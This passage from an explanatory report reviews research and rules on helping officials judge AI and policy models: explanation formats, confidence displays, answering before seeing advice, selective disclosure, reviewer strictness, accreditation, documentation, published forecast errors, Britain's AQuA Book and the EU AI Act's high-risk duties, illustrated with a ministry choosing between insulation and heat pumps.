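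### Showing the cases where behaviour changed most

Agencies update their models, and people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a way to counter this assumption, using a simple computer game with 280 participants. A program moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its moves, and the system replaced its learned decision rule with one that fitted the corrections better. Most participants then chose between the old rule and the new one.

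Before choosing between the two rules, one group watched both play on the board they had just corrected. Another group watched them on the board where the rules' scores differed most. When the new rule was worse overall, 42.0% of the first group's choices were right, below the 50% expected by chance, compared with 72.7% of the second group's. The second group also did slightly better when the new rule was an improvement. The contrasting board therefore widened the gap between how often people accepted better rules and how often they accepted worse ones by at least 30 points. No other proposal has such a clear experimental result.

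Participants could not tell that they had received the better explanation. The two groups were about equally satisfied, and those who saw the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well it showed the effect of their corrections.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew the exact formula for the score. The participants were not experts, but they knew the rules of the game, so they could see that walking into lava was bad. The researchers caution that the method may not work in richer settings.

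Suppose last year's version of the energy model recommended insulation and this year's recommends heat pumps. Analysts could search for the homes on which the two versions differ most. They might find old stone cottages, which the new version predicts a heat pump will keep warm without insulation. A heating engineer could identify that as a mistake today. But if the versions differ most over the price of electricity in 2038, the comparison would show officials the main difference without helping them decide which version is right.

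### Stating the model's confidence

A model's stated confidence could, in principle, help people decide when to rely on it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 people who guessed from census records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. These participants chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at all confidence levels.

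Yet the participants' final answers were no more accurate. The same records were hard for both the AI and people, so participants who sensibly doubted the AI when its confidence was low had no better answer of their own. An explanation that exposes bad advice improves a decision only if the person has a better alternative. Zhang and colleagues also tried a chart of Shapley values, which improved neither trust nor accuracy, but only nine people saw it.

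People may also follow a model's stated confidence when it doesn't indicate accuracy. *Show me the evidence* used claims chosen so that a high certainty score was no more likely to accompany a right verdict than a wrong one. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which expressing uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

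In the income experiment, the researchers could check the AI's confidence against thousands of census records. But if the energy model recommends heat pumps with 70% confidence, nobody can check whether seven in ten similar recommendations were right, so the figure is another claim for officials to question. They could ask how accurate the model's shorter forecasts have been, such as those of yearly heat pump installations over the past ten years, and treat its confidence about 2040 as unproven.

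### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see advice first may start from it and adjust too little. A simple remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* concludes that these techniques reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but it also describes an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such techniques failed. People who least enjoy effortful thinking benefited least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

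A good explanation should reduce overreliance without making people reject more good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, some participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed the AI less often than people who saw its answer from the start, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice. This is the opposite of Explanation A, because people accept less of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

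Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond AI advice* that people not see the AI's advice at all. One person and the AI judge a case independently. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin-cancer diagnoses and news headlines. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

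| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person sees the advice and decides | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision sided with a right AI | 34% | 71% |
| Final decision sided with a wrong AI | 20% | 53% |
| **Gap** | **14 points** | **18 points** |

The tiebreak raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points overall, with at least a slight improvement in all ten datasets. But it widened the gap by only four points. Most of the benefit came from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right 77% of the time. With a less accurate AI, the advantage would shrink or disappear. The method also did worse than explained advice in some comparisons where people were little better than chance at the task, because their tiebreaks were close to guesses.

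The energy ministry could copy this with fairly little effort. One team of officials writes down its choice before opening the model's report. If the team and the model disagree, a second team decides without seeing either answer. The ministry can follow this procedure without knowing the outcome, but it can't tell whether the procedure helped, because it doesn't know how often its model or its officials are right about such decisions.

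Writing down a choice might also make people less willing to change it. Christensen and Moynihan found that Danish politicians relied more on their political attitudes when they had to justify their evaluations. A private estimate that an official can revise without embarrassment is probably safer than a signed position.

### Arguments for and against each option

*Show me the evidence* describes Tim Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, in which the system would present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, and leave the choice to the person. People might think harder about the evidence if they aren't given an answer first. There is little experimental research on this idea, so the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

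The standard for explanations also needs adapting when people receive no recommendation, because they have no advice to accept or reject. Researchers would have to count how often people choose correctly and compare that with how often they do so when they get a recommendation.

In the ministry, the result would look much like a traditional options paper, with the strongest evidence for and against each option, insulation and heat pumps. This suits a decision that depends partly on values. A minister may care more about cold homes this winter than about emissions in 2040, and a single recommendation hides that choice. The format also works when the outcome is unknown, at least as a way of organising the argument.

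Giving readers the case for each side without the model's conclusion has risks that justify testing it before adoption. A language model can write an equally fluent page for a strong case and a weak one, and readers may assume that cases of equal length are equally strong. People may also pick the arguments they already liked. When Baekgaard and colleagues gave Danish politicians more evidence, the politicians' prior attitudes mattered more. And if the model is reliable, leaving out its conclusion withholds useful information.

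### Showing advice only where it helps

If advice helps people with some cases and misleads them on others, a system could learn when to show it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing information as the reduction in people's expected error:

value = error without the information − error with it

Suppose that in one kind of case, officials make the wrong choice 30% of the time alone and 20% of the time with the advice. The value of showing the advice is 10 percentage points, so the system should show it. If the error rates are 15% alone and 25% with the advice, the value is −10 points and the system should withhold it. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that when the system can show advice in only a limited share of cases, the best rule is to pick those with the highest positive values.

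One test of selective disclosure, which shows people an AI's advice only in some cases, used emails that people had to classify as legitimate or fraudulent. In existing data, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw an AI's answer. In a simulation that allowed advice on up to 30% of the emails, selective disclosure raised accuracy to about 81%.

In a live test, 545 people each classified 20 emails or blurry pictures, and saw advice either when the system chose to show it or when they asked for it. With pictures, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could be chance. Part of the reason the system's choices didn't help with emails may be that people followed unrequested advice 85% of the time, compared with 96% when they had asked for it.

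The method needs a large set of past cases with known answers, in which some people decided with the advice and comparable people decided without it. A team that inspects hundreds of houses could collect these. The energy ministry could not, because it chooses a heating policy perhaps once a decade and won't know for years whether it chose correctly. The ministry would also struggle to defend in public withholding a recommendation from a minister because a program predicted that the minister would misuse it.

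A ministry can, however, create practice cases with known faults. Before the real decision, analysts could prepare twenty versions of the model's report and plant a serious error in half of them, such as a heat-pump saving twice as large as the trial found. Some officials would see one explanation format and the rest another, and each official would accept or reject every version. The better format is the one with the larger difference between the share of sound reports accepted and the share of faulty reports accepted. Telling officials afterwards which reports were faulty would also give them the quick feedback that Berger, Burton and colleagues think explanations need. The exercise can only include errors the analysts have thought of, so officials who do well may still miss other errors in a real report.

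## What can review, documentation and participation add?

Few ministers will search twenty versions of a model's report for planted errors, so most have to rely on someone else to question the model. That can be reasonable, but only if the checks would have stopped a bad model.

### What is a reviewer's approval worth?

Suppose a ministry has 100 models, 80 of them sound and 20 with a serious fault. It can use them all without review, or send them to a lenient or a strict reviewer.

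| | Sound models approved | Faulty models approved | Share of approved models that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Lenient reviewer | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| Strict reviewer | 72 | 4 | 95% |

A minister learns almost nothing from the lenient reviewer's approval, though the certificate may look the same as the strict reviewer's. Strict review also has a drawback, because the ministry loses eight sound models. A minister should therefore ask how many models a reviewer has rejected or sent back for changes.

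A ministry could also test its reviewers by secretly giving them models with known faults. Britain's energy department does something similar in training, according to the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Officials examine a model with deliberate errors to learn the department's checking procedure, but they are not graded.

Reviewers can be independent of a team and still share its assumptions. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, point out that external reviewers usually come from organisations with similar models. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pension model Pensim2, used the same type of simulation, so it was good at judging the details but unlikely to ask whether this was the right type of model. A ministry can reduce the problem by including one reviewer who would have used a different method.

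### Verification, validation and accreditation

Armed forces have used simulations since at least the 1950s and have developed formal procedures for approving them. *[In]Credible Models* (Belfrage, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part civilian version for agent-based models. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that it behaves enough like the real world. For accreditation, independent people decide, on behalf of the organisation that will use the model, whether it is good enough for a particular purpose.

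A flood model that adds up damage incorrectly fails verification. If it adds correctly but assumes that rain never soaks into the ground, it fails validation. A model that passes both might still deserve accreditation only for comparing flood walls in one valley, not for setting insurance premiums nationwide.

The US Coast Guard's procedure, which the paper uses as its example, starts by considering the problem and whether a simulation suits it. Officials then set the criteria that the model must meet, choose an accreditor and approve the accreditor's plan. The final decision is recorded in writing and can accept the whole model or limit its use. If somebody later changes the model by more than a set amount, it needs to be accredited again.

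In the proposed version for public bodies, an accreditation unit chooses the tests and pass marks before anybody programs the model. The unit's members should be neither the modellers nor the policymakers. The modellers keep a running record of every test, its result and any change they made afterwards. Once the policy is in force, the organisation evaluates both the policy and the model.

Setting the pass marks before testing may be the most useful part. The Brazilian team that used a program to sort citizens' proposals had accuracy scores for it, but nobody had agreed how accurate it needed to be. After seeing the scores, people who want to use a model can usually find a reason to call them good enough.

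Belfrage, Johansson and colleagues accept that assessment is slow and expensive, and they don't want it for models that inform no decisions. The unit's members would need to understand both agent-based models and the subject, and a small city may employ nobody who does. Military procedures are also not a perfect fit for policy models, because training simulations tend to cover processes that people already understand, while modelling a society involves much more uncertainty. They call their framework a stylised depiction, not a finished prescription. But an earlier review of agent-based models in policymaking, covering projects back to 2000, found no mention of a public body formally assessing a model's quality before using it.

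### Documentation and published code

Outsiders can check a model only if somebody has written down how it works. In *The Transparency Imperative*, Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) searched 34 publications about agent-based policy models for three kinds of documentation: a model specification, evidence of testing, and a written report of the results for the organisation that would use them.

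Only three of the 34 had all three kinds, even though the researchers' definition of a test included an expert's opinion that the model looked right. None met stricter criteria, which required published code, a standard description and more formal tests. Some teams may have done more than they published, but unpublished tests don't help outsiders.

Epidemiologists at Imperial College London reported COVID-19 results that influenced governments worldwide, and critics objected that the team had not disclosed the model's specification. Without it, readers could see what the model predicted but could not properly judge its assumptions.

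Good documentation takes time to write and soon goes out of date. Belfrage and colleagues expect modellers to hand some of the work to language models, which might be more thorough than people but might also describe features the model being documented doesn't have. A ministry can test its documentation by asking an analyst from another team to use it to reproduce one published figure.

Publishing the code does not mean that anybody will read it. The developers of Britain's 2050 calculator, an emissions tool, made it open to everyone. They told Kolkman that very few people looked at the documentation, and they felt that people became less inclined to contest the results. This was only their impression, but it is plausible, because people may assume that someone else has checked the code.

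### Transparency to whom?

Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to find fault with it. Such an audience is hard to assemble because few people have the skills, and reviewing a model can take so long that its developers change it before the review ends. Reading the code of a model that learns from data may not reveal how it will behave. Publishing code can also help people cheat, which is why even fairly open companies keep some of it secret.

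These are good reasons not to rely on publication alone, but they do little to weaken the case for publishing. One capable critic is enough, but that person may not examine the model until a decision has gone wrong, and will need the code to do it. Analysts may also take more care if they expect somebody to read their work.

Kolkman wants governments to set up a watchdog for all algorithms used in government, so that scrutiny doesn't depend on volunteers. He notes that environmental modellers have spent decades on methods and guidelines for explaining their models, but these haven't prevented major incidents. He concedes that a watchdog would be expensive and would have trouble with proprietary algorithms.

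It is easy to underestimate how much work review takes. If two people needed a month to review each of the 660 models that Kolkman and his colleagues once listed, a full round would take 110 person-years. A staff of 22 could finish it in five years, but many of the models would have changed by then. Reviewing a random tenth of the models each year would take 11 staff and give each model a 41% chance of being reviewed at least once within five years, which might be enough to make analysts careful.

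A watchdog could also become lenient, particularly if the government it criticises sets its budget. Kolkman bases his argument on the failure of guidelines and gives no example of a watchdog that has done better. Even so, a watchdog with the power to demand a company's code could learn things that volunteers cannot.

### Publishing past errors

A forecaster's track record is easier for a minister to understand than a technical review. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, publishes reports that compare its forecasts with what happened. Compiling such a record takes few resources, but the organisation has to admit its mistakes in public.

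Average error can make a bad forecasting record look good, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one model's unemployment forecasts are 3 points too high, 3 too low, 3 too high and 3 too low. Its average error is zero, although every forecast is off by 3 points. A model that is always 1 point too high has an average error of 1, but it is far more useful. A minister should ask for the typical size of the errors as well as their average.

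A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a model predicts 10,000 deaths, the government responds with restrictions and 2,000 people die, the forecast missed by 8,000 but may have been right about what would have happened without the restrictions. A fair record therefore has to include the policies each forecast assumed.

Organisations can also publish what they learned from a mistake. When Britain's Department for Education miscalculated schools' funding for 2024–25, it held an internal review and then published an independent one. *The AQuA Book* reports that the reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility. Such openness will last only if officials who admit errors keep their jobs more often than those who hide them.

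### British rules

*The AQuA Book* is the British government's guidance on checking analysis. The first edition appeared in 2015, after the Treasury reviewed the models behind important government decisions. The 2025 edition adds advice on AI and other black-box models, including those whose workings a company keeps secret. It distinguishes between what officials must do and what they may do.

| What the guidance asks for | Force |
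|---|---|
| Somebody other than the analyst formally checks the analysis | Required |
| The analyst writes user documentation and describes the limits on using the analysis | Required |
| The department lists its business-critical models publicly at least once a year | Comply or explain |
| The department publishes code, data and assumptions | Optional |

A model is business-critical if it strongly influences funding or operations, if a department's business plan depends on it, or if an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. The Government Analysis Function recommends a log that records each assumption, its effect, who made it and who signed it off. Such a log would have helped the Pensim2 analyst who did not know where some of the model's parameters came from.

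The rules leave some large gaps. A colleague in the same department may check the analysis, though important work calls for more separation. A department can leave a model off the public list because the policy is still under development, even though outside criticism could still change the decision at that stage. An entry needs only the model's name, its purpose and links to anything already published, so a reader may not learn how often the model has been wrong.

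A separate standard, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, sets out what departments must disclose about the algorithms they use, including AI. The government also set up a panel of outside advisers on responsible AI, which first met in March 2026. The panel is not the watchdog that Kolkman wants. Its chair, Tennison (2026), writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that it "is not a governance body" and cannot vouch for public bodies' behaviour.

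### EU law

Unlike guidance, the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but its main duties cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must write technical documentation and give users instructions. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override them. In many cases, people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

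Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

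The right to an explanation will probably have little effect before December 2027. The right itself is outside the postponed chapter, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which are in that chapter.

These duties apply to a policy simulation only if it meets two tests. First, it must be an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Belfrage and colleagues think agent-based models could qualify but are unsure about autonomy, since an analyst normally supervises each run. They advise modellers to assume that the Act applies.

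Other texts suggest a narrower reading. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and Conventus Law's *EU* notes that the Commission's guidelines also exclude mathematical optimisation and physics-based systems. On that reading, the Act probably covers a learned decision rule but not a simulation with hand-written equations. Regression, which fits a weighted formula to data, is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude it when it speeds up an optimisation, but ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act otherwise still covers it.

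The second test is whether the system is high-risk. A model that scores students or job applicants may well be, but a simulation of national pension costs or carbon targets doesn't obviously match any use on the list. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

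Under the Act, a program that helps decide one student's university place will probably need documentation and human oversight, while a simulation that shapes taxes for a whole country may need neither. The Act mainly addresses harm to individuals, so ministers cannot treat compliance with it as evidence that a simulation is any good.

### Building models with the people who use them

*What makes a good model?* (Garnham, Hill O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 papers on simulations for social and economic policy. It found eleven recommendations, six about the model and five about how people develop it.

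| The model | Its development |
|---|---|
| Keep it as simple as possible | Collaborate with users and others with a stake in it |
| Use the best data available, including qualitative data | Frame the problem in a way that makes sense to users |
| Check the code, and test its sensitivity and robustness | Respond to changes in the world and in politics |
| Validate the outputs | Invite outside experts and the public to challenge it |
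| Make it run on users' systems | Embed it in the organisation, with training and maintenance |
| Document it for different audiences | |

The list resembles Kolkman's criteria for acceptance but does not independently support them, because his study of eight models is one of the 36 papers. More than half of the papers criticised the use of models for purposes they were not designed for, such as presenting a model built to explore a theory as a prediction of a policy's effects.

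Garnham and colleagues admit that their review has a serious weakness. Most of the papers they reviewed were single case studies or commentaries by experienced academic modellers, and very few gathered the views of policy analysts or decision-makers. The eleven recommendations are therefore mostly what modellers believe their users need. Garnham and colleagues also could not tell which recommendations matter most, or whether some interfere with others. For example, long collaboration might make a model too slow to keep up with politics. They planned to investigate both questions through interviews and workshops with decision-makers in 2025 and 2026.

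The evidence that participation helps a model gain acceptance is better than the evidence that it improves decisions. The strongest evidence of better decisions comes from the British flood research, where working with local people produced an option that professional modellers had missed.

Participation was less effective in the two water projects that Belfrage, Lorig and Davidsson reviewed. Some participants resisted unwelcome results, in one case from a simulation that the group had validated together. Helping to build a model may persuade people that it is accurate without making them willing to act on results they dislike.

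Participation also takes time from people who have other jobs, and the loudest or best-paid people in the room can dominate. It becomes a formality when the modellers settle the design before inviting anyone. A minister can check for this by asking what the participants changed. A new option or a corrected assumption, rather than a cosmetic change to the charts, suggests that the modellers listened.

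A fair test of whether participation improves a model would give two teams the same problem, time and money, but have only one of them work with local people. Experts who didn't know which team was which could then count the workable options and mistaken assumptions in each model. Surveys of whether participants liked the process cannot show whether the model improved, because people may feel attached to a model they helped to build even if it is wrong.
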